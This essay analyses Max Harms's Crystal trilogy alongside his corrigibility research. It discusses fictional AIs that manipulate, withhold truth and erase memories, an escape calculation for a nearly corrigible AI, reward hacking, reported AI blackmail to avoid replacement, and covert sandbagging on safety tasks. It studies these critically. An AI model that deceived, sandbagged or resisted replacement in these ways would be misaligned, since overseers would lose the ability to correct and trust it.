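The angels follow fairly directly from Face's goal. She wants to know people completely, and she can know a mind running inside her own better than any lover could. She wants people to love her, and she can shape what they become. She also wants them to last, but their bodies die. Face can do this to Zephyr without ever having to stop caring about her.

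### Is this still The Purpose?

The first novel's Goodreads blurb describes Face's goal as understanding all humans and gaining their adoration. By the last chapter she describes it as knowing and being known, and in the epilogue it includes knowing oneself and being human. The narrator also calls herself a god and says she is humanity.

In Crystal Eternity, Face has an ontological crisis over the word "human", as she did over "me" in the second book. She first extends the word to people who live as software, then to herself, because she contains them. She finally defines humans as beings who come into the world unfinished and keep building themselves through their choices. This describes growing up fairly well, but it fits Face better than any human in the trilogy, because she has been rewriting herself for most of it.

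She has arguably fulfilled the original goal. She understands Zephyr from the inside, Zephyr loves her, and she still expects every human in the universe to learn her name and cry out with love. The narrator says that Xandra and eighty-five others, besides Zephyr and the dog, are alive somewhere in the sky, so she now has far fewer people to win over.

That last point shows the flaw in the case. When Face first woke, there were billions of people to know. Nearly all of them are now dead, yet she says she has won. That makes sense only if "all humans" means whoever is left, or if she can supply the humans herself. Her wish to be adored hasn't changed, but what she now means by humanity is largely her own creation, and nobody else was in a position to object to the change.

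### Athena, the angels and Xandra

One of the angels, a version of Zephyr, flies to the Nexus and asks to speak to the survivors. Athena gives her an hour. The angel starts with Xandra, who is lying on a bed next to her border collie, Major, in a spotless child's room with fake daylight at the window.

Athena has told Xandra nothing about the eruption of the Sun or the death of Acorn. When the angel starts to explain, Athena cuts her off and offers Xandra a sedative and a video game. Athena says that a child needs a normal childhood, that understanding can come later, and that she could erase the memories if they are too heavy.

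Athena has a better case than this suggests. Xandra is nine and has just lost her parents and her planet. The angel visiting her thinks hundreds of times faster than she does and is partly Face, a mind designed to win people's love. The angel talks gently about her own dead mother, then suggests that recordings might be enough to bring Xandra's father back. Although she says "maybe", she doesn't tell Xandra that people rebuilt this way would not be the same, which she had admitted to herself shortly before while thinking of her own family in Wisconsin. Athena also asks what the angels will turn into once they have lived longer than any human has, and gets no real answer. Athena thinks that being human means running, breathing and singing, and that somebody ought to keep a place where people can still do those things.

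The angel replies that being human means finding out what being human is, and that nobody can do this while a guardian hides the world from them. Her facts about Acorn and the Sun are true, and Athena was withholding them. Xandra also knows when she chooses that Zephyr may be lying, but says that at least Zephyr doesn't treat her like a baby. Adults have been sending her out of the room for the whole book. Myrodyn shouted at her mother that Xandra deserved to know what was happening, but now an AI built on his ideas wants to take the knowledge out of her head.

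Athena is right that a grieving child shouldn't have to make this decision in an hour with a persuasive stranger. Her argument is much weaker when applied to the adults aboard, whom she also calls her children. Erasing memories is indefensible for any of them, because it gets rid of the person who might have objected. Neither Athena nor Face is corrigible, since neither gives the people she looks after any means of correcting her.

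Athena does let Xandra go, on condition that the angel leaves the others in peace. The angel promises.

### The voice in the epilogue

The narrator of the last chapter has seen all this only in a recording. She is one of many copies of Face that Vision is running under Mars, hoping to learn how Face made the Sun erupt. She is neither the Face who died in the Sun nor the angel who took Xandra. The copies secretly share thoughts and use one of Vision's damaged ships to contact the Nexus. Athena replies with the recording to show that an angel has already promised to stay away. The narrator decides that Athena faked the promise. Her evidence is a feeling that something is off and the belief that Athena's ethics won't let her stand in the way of anyone who chooses the truth.

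In the epilogue, Face addresses the reader directly as someone living in a false world that Athena has made. She says she has told her story to wake the reader up. She says angels are waiting among the stars, and the reader should stand up, call her name, celebrate it and give glory to The Purpose. All three novels turn out to be a message to Athena's captives. That would also explain how Face can report Xandra's thoughts, because Vision had machines copy every memory from the people in the Nexus and gave the results to her copies of Face.

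A reader could take this as an honest offer of freedom. Athena does lie to her people, at least by omission, and they can't choose another life if they don't know there is one. By this point Face has also confessed to the fake virus, the monster she invented for Zephyr and months of calculated charm, and a con artist would surely have left some of that out.

But Face began this book with a confession. She told Patel that she had lied, that she was the part that loved people, and that there was a danger only she could help with, which got her out of the box. The epilogue uses the same tactics. If Athena's conscience won't let her hold anyone who fights for the truth, Face only has to get people to fight. Athena is descended from Heart, and Face once explained to Zephyr how Vision had beaten Heart by exploiting her scruples.

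Her promises are also shaky, because this copy of Face has never visited the angels' new home and nearly all she knows about it comes from a recording that she herself says has been doctored. She is also breaking the angel's promise, if that promise was real.

So the message may be manipulative even if what it says about Athena is true. Face would send it whether or not the people in the Nexus benefited from hearing it, because she needs them to know and love her. Someone who only wanted to free them would have to accept that some would learn the truth, thank their rescuer and want nothing more to do with her. The epilogue doesn't explain how anyone who joins Face could later leave her, though it does explain how to leave Athena.

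## Harms's research, readers' accounts and tests of AI systems

The trilogy describes in detail how a few minds with simple goals could ruin a planet. It can't show how likely that is, because Harms chose the goals, the aliens and the order of events. In an October 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he makes the similar point that people find a story more believable as it gains detail, although each added detail could be wrong. If a plot needs ten independent events and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening, the whole plot has about an 11 per cent chance. Harms thinks any particular story about AI is very unlikely to come true. He advises changing a detail to see whether the ending changes.

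The loss of the Earth in *Crystal Eternity* does fairly well on this test. Without Xandra's invitation, Acorn would still have robot tanks and governments would still want its help. Without the nameless, governments would have less reason to arm Acorn, but the war in Africa would already have given it a start. The survivors' part of the story does worse, because they depend on Ro, a law of nature that Harms invented. But every version assumes that Acorn can outthink the people using it and wants to expand, and the evidence for that has to come from outside the novels.

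Fiction can at least prompt people to investigate a problem. Harms opens an essay on the subject, published the day *Red Heart* came out, with President Reagan watching *War Games* in 1983. In the film, a teenage hacker gets into a military computer and nearly starts a world war. Reagan then ordered a security review, which found that the problem was much worse than he had thought.

### An AI that wants to be corrected

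*0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) introduces a series of essays on what goals an advanced AI should have. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target". Harms would prefer the world to stop developing more capable AI until the science of controlling it catches up. If people go ahead anyway, he thinks corrigibility should be the AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) makes the same proposal for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

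Harms explained the idea to 80,000 Hours in terms of an agent (the AI) and a principal (the person or group it works for). A corrigible agent keeps its principal informed and able to fix its mistakes, even when it becomes much more powerful than the principal. The enchanted brooms in Disney's *Fantasia* are not corrigible, since they keep fetching water after Mickey Mouse tells them to stop.

Corrigibility requires more than obedience. Suppose the principal orders an AI to shut down without knowing that a spy in the server room is waiting to tamper with the machine. A corrigible AI would warn the principal about the spy before shutting down, while a merely obedient one would just shut down. In the first novel, Naresh wanted only an obedient AI.

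Researchers at MIRI had earlier tried to design an AI that pursued some other goal and would also let people switch it off. These aims conflict because an AI can't pursue its goal while it is off. If its makers reward it for being shut down, it may shut itself down immediately or frighten them into doing it. The researchers made an agent indifferent to shutdown in a toy problem, but judged the solution too fragile. Harms came to think that the other goal caused the conflict, and that it would disappear if corrigibility were the AI's only goal.

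Sacrifice, the obedient subagent in *Crystal Society*, is a good illustration, although Harms doesn't use her as one. The other minds in her machine had different goals, and they murdered her because she kept getting in their way. A single AI with mixed goals might have a similar reason to get rid of its own obedience.

Harms doesn't expect anyone to make an AI perfectly corrigible. He imagines one that cares 99 per cent about corrigibility and 1 per cent about making paperclips, and says nobody knows whether it would escape. A calculation with invented numbers shows why the percentages can't settle the question. Let perfect corrigibility score 1, and let *P* be the score for all the paperclips the AI could make once free. Staying is worth 0.99. An escape attempt that gives up all corrigibility and succeeds with probability *q* is worth 0.01 × *q* × *P*. Escape is therefore the better choice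 when *q* × *P* is more than 99. A weak AI that would probably be caught, and could make few paperclips if it got away, would stay and help its makers find the flaw. The same AI with the same goals would leave if it could gain control of a planet's worth of factories.

So Harms wants people to correct the AI while it is still weak. He hopes that an almost corrigible AI is on the side of a valley, an image he shares with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and that its makers can move it towards full corrigibility at the bottom because it mostly wants to help them. He pictures nearly all other goals as flat ground, where an AI stays put because it wants to keep the goal it has. Face, who is on flat ground, rewrites almost everything about herself but examines every successor on The Purpose before letting it take over.

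Harms has since added a warning that his mathematical version of corrigibility "failed catastrophically". He had tried to measure how much say an AI leaves a person over what happens. In November 2025 he conceded that an AI could score well by deferring to people only in hypothetical cases while doing terrible things in the real one. He also conceded that the valley metaphor is misleading, because two AIs might behave almost equally well yet be built so differently that no series of small repairs would turn one into the other. He now expects that, without a much better theory of minds, serious hidden faults will remain after the visible ones are gone.

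The broken formula weakens the proposal only to a limited extent, since developers could still train an AI on examples of corrigible behaviour. The problem with the valley is more serious, because the valley was the main reason to think a near miss could be repaired. Harms had already said in 2024 that he didn't know whether the valley's pull would be stronger than the opposing pull towards survival and power. He still thinks corrigibility is the best target available.

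### Would a corrigible Athena be better?

Harms has another reason for not simply telling an AI to do good. Philosophers have argued for thousands of years about what good is, and he told 80,000 Hours that we wouldn't know what to ask for even if we had a genie that granted wishes exactly. A small mistake could also grow as the AI became more powerful. He imagines an AI that has learned nearly all human values but gives boredom slightly the wrong weight, and so leaves everyone living like zombies.

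Athena is close to this. She cares about health, safety and childhood, but puts too little value on people knowing the truth. This would be a small fault in a babysitter, because the parents could overrule her, but nobody aboard the Nexus can overrule Athena. A corrigible guardian would have told the adults about the Sun and the death of Acorn without being asked, and let them change how it treated them.

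Face sometimes tells people the truth too, but she doesn't give them any control. She confesses to Patel so that his staff will argue while she takes over their station. A corrigible AI waking up on Mars would have told Patel about the danger and left him in charge of the station, even if it believed it could run it better. People might have died as a result, because Acorn was moving quickly and Patel's staff could have spent weeks deciding whether to believe a machine that had already lied to them.

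A corrigible guardian could also be worse than Athena. If its principal ordered it to torture the passengers, it would have no morality of its own that would make it refuse. Harms accepts this and calls misuse one of the main dangers of his plan. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), he suggests making the principal a team of especially trustworthy people who must all agree, though he doesn't think this is guaranteed to work. Requiring agreement makes it hard for one bad member to misuse the AI, but it also means that a rescue could be blocked by a single frightened member.

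Judging by the dates, Harms's corrigibility research probably didn't shape the trilogy. He started *Crystal Society* in 2014 and says he began thinking about corrigibility again in 2022 or 2023. He has said that his research at MIRI inspires his stories, but he joined MIRI three years after starting the first novel. When 80,000 Hours asked about the trilogy, he said that in 2014 people commonly expected a single AI to get ahead of all the others and take over, and that he wondered what would happen with several AIs in the same robot. He didn't mention corrigibility.

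Harms (2026) explains in *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* that he wrote *Red Heart* partly as an accessible introduction to corrigibility. In the novel, an American spy infiltrates a secret Chinese project to build an AI whose only goal is corrigibility. The humans in the Crystal trilogy have no way to correct Face, whereas the danger in *Red Heart* is that the wrong person may be able to correct the AI. Harms calls the premise unrealistic because he doesn't believe China has a secret project on that scale.

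### What readers made of it

On Goodreads, 250 of the 300 people who rated Harms's *Crystal Mentality* gave it four or five stars, and none gave it one star. These readers were probably inclined to like it, because people who disliked the free first novel had little reason to buy the second.

Some of the warmest reviews praise the parts that work best as thought experiments. One reader thought the sequel vastly better than *Crystal Society* because it follows an AI through an ontological crisis and an intelligence explosion from the inside. A reviewer writing in Spanish admired the same crisis and how the minds develop the basic drives that the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described in 2008, such as survival and gathering resources. These reviews are decent evidence that Harms can explain an idea, but not evidence about whether a real AI would go through anything similar.

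The complaints are mostly about the storytelling. One reviewer thought that Harms kept explaining ideas he had already established, and wanted chapters from the other siblings' points of view. Others found Zephyr dull or grew tired of her repeated crises of faith in Crystal, and one noticed that the other human characters don't stay around for long. Readers disagreed about the nameless, whom one called well done and another called one-dimensional. One reader found Crystal less compelling as it became less human, but thought this was a natural way for an AI to develop.

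The most interesting complaint is about the battle for control. One reviewer wrote that readers were in on the scheming in the first book, as in a heist film, but in the second they learn about plans after they have been carried out. The reviewer blamed the leaps in technology for this. A deeper problem is that Harms can't write out the plans of a mind much cleverer than he is. When Mirror outgrows Face, readers have to take Harms's word that its plans would work. Face's unexplained message to Acorn's fleet in *Crystal Eternity* is the extreme case. The novels are therefore least useful as evidence where superior intelligence decides what happens.

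In January 2025 one reader recommended the book as a guide to changes under way in AI laboratories, and warned that real developers use far less security than Crystal had to get past. That may be true, but the evidence would have to come from the laboratories, not the novel. Another reader praised Harms for making readers root for the villain and cheer the heroine's death, which suggests that Face charms some readers as well as characters.

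The same page has only passing remarks about *Crystal Eternity*. One reader who had finished the trilogy felt that the first book built the world and both sequels merely continued the story. Another was tempted to read the third book despite its "subpar reviews". Harms told 80,000 Hours that a decent number of people had said his work got them into AI safety, but readers who were unimpressed by the books had less reason to write to him.

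### Tests of AI systems

The biggest difference between Crystal and today's AI is where the goals come from. In Rome, engineers choose each subagent's goals. The Purpose is a piece of writing that Face can copy, check and install in her successors. Harms told 80,000 Hours that researchers once expected to build real AI this way, by thinking hard about the right goals and then coding them in. Developers now train a model by rewarding the behaviour they like. They can observe what it does, but they can't look inside it and read a list of its goals.

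One of his favourite examples is an AI trained to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to race, and they gave it points for passing checkpoints and picking up speed boosts. It found a small area where the boosts kept reappearing and stayed there collecting them instead of finishing the race.

In the novels, only Safety wants to survive for its own sake, but Harms expects training to give AIs the same desire. An AI is running in almost every exercise in which it earns a reward, so it may learn to value running as well as doing the task. To prevent this, developers would need plenty of exercises in which the AI succeeds by destroying itself, and Harms says he has never seen such an exercise.

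In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a test of what models would do to avoid being replaced. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some models used blackmail even when their replacement would pursue the same goal, though a model with only that goal should have had no reason to prevent the replacement.

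Those models are now old, and the researchers had deliberately left them few alternatives to blackmail. When asked to consider whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the trials where it decided the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it decided it was being tested. The models had also learned from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and they may have been continuing a familiar plot. If so, the experiment reveals less about a lasting wish to survive.

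Crystal's minds also pretend to be obedient when tested. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding work framed as safety research than on matched work framed as improving AI's abilities, and didn't disclose this.

The tests support the novels' picture of machines that resist replacement and hide what they are doing. They give much less support to the idea that each sibling wants one thing, knows what it is and never stops wanting it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Harms, objected that current models seem muddled and full of conflicting drives. Harms replied that they are becoming more coherent, and that the models which work for hours on hard mathematics already show a strong drive. That may be true, but a model can persist at a task somebody has set without having a private, lifelong goal. An AI that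 couldn't state its own goal could not examine its successors as Mirror does.

Face's ontological crisis remains partly relevant despite the change. Harms named connecting a word such as "human" to the right things in the world as another unsolved problem. Wiblin answered that today's models seem to pick up ordinary categories from their training. That helps with ordinary humans, but Face gets into trouble over people who live as software, and ordinary examples don't settle whether they count as human. Harms compares this to evolution, which "designed" humans to spread their DNA. If everyone on Earth moved into a digital heaven, all the DNA would be gone, but he can imagine the people there thinking it had turned out well. Zephyr feels the same about becoming an angel.

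Both experiments examined one model at a time, so neither tested whether several AIs would turn on one another, the main subject of *Crystal Mentality*. When asked how he might be wrong about AI, Harms suggested that all intelligent minds might discover that careful cooperation gets them more than war does, though he doesn't expect this. Face argues instead that alliances must collapse, but real AIs might go on dealing with each other indefinitely.

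There has been even less work on corrigibility. In October 2025 Harms said that he knew of practically no experiments on it as he understood it, and no benchmark, although a single researcher could build one. He now runs a small fund for such work. In its first round, the fund received more than 100 applications for a total of about $2.5 million, and Harms awarded $132,000 to eight of them. The largest grant, $35,000, went to Ian Kahn, who is building a benchmark that puts AI agents in realistic simulated situations and will try to train a model with corrigibility as its only goal.

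Two of the other projects address problems that Crystal's minds raise in the novels. Florian Dietz is studying models with a separate channel for reporting their own bad behaviour, which is roughly the job Advocate was supposed to do. Advocate had to catch siblings who were hiding from it, and Dietz's channel will similarly have to work when a model tends to conceal what it has done. A doctor whom Harms names only as Nick R. received $1,500 to study cases in which an AI overrides a person's decision because it predicts that the person will be much better off. Athena would override a grieving child's decision in this way and describe it as care.
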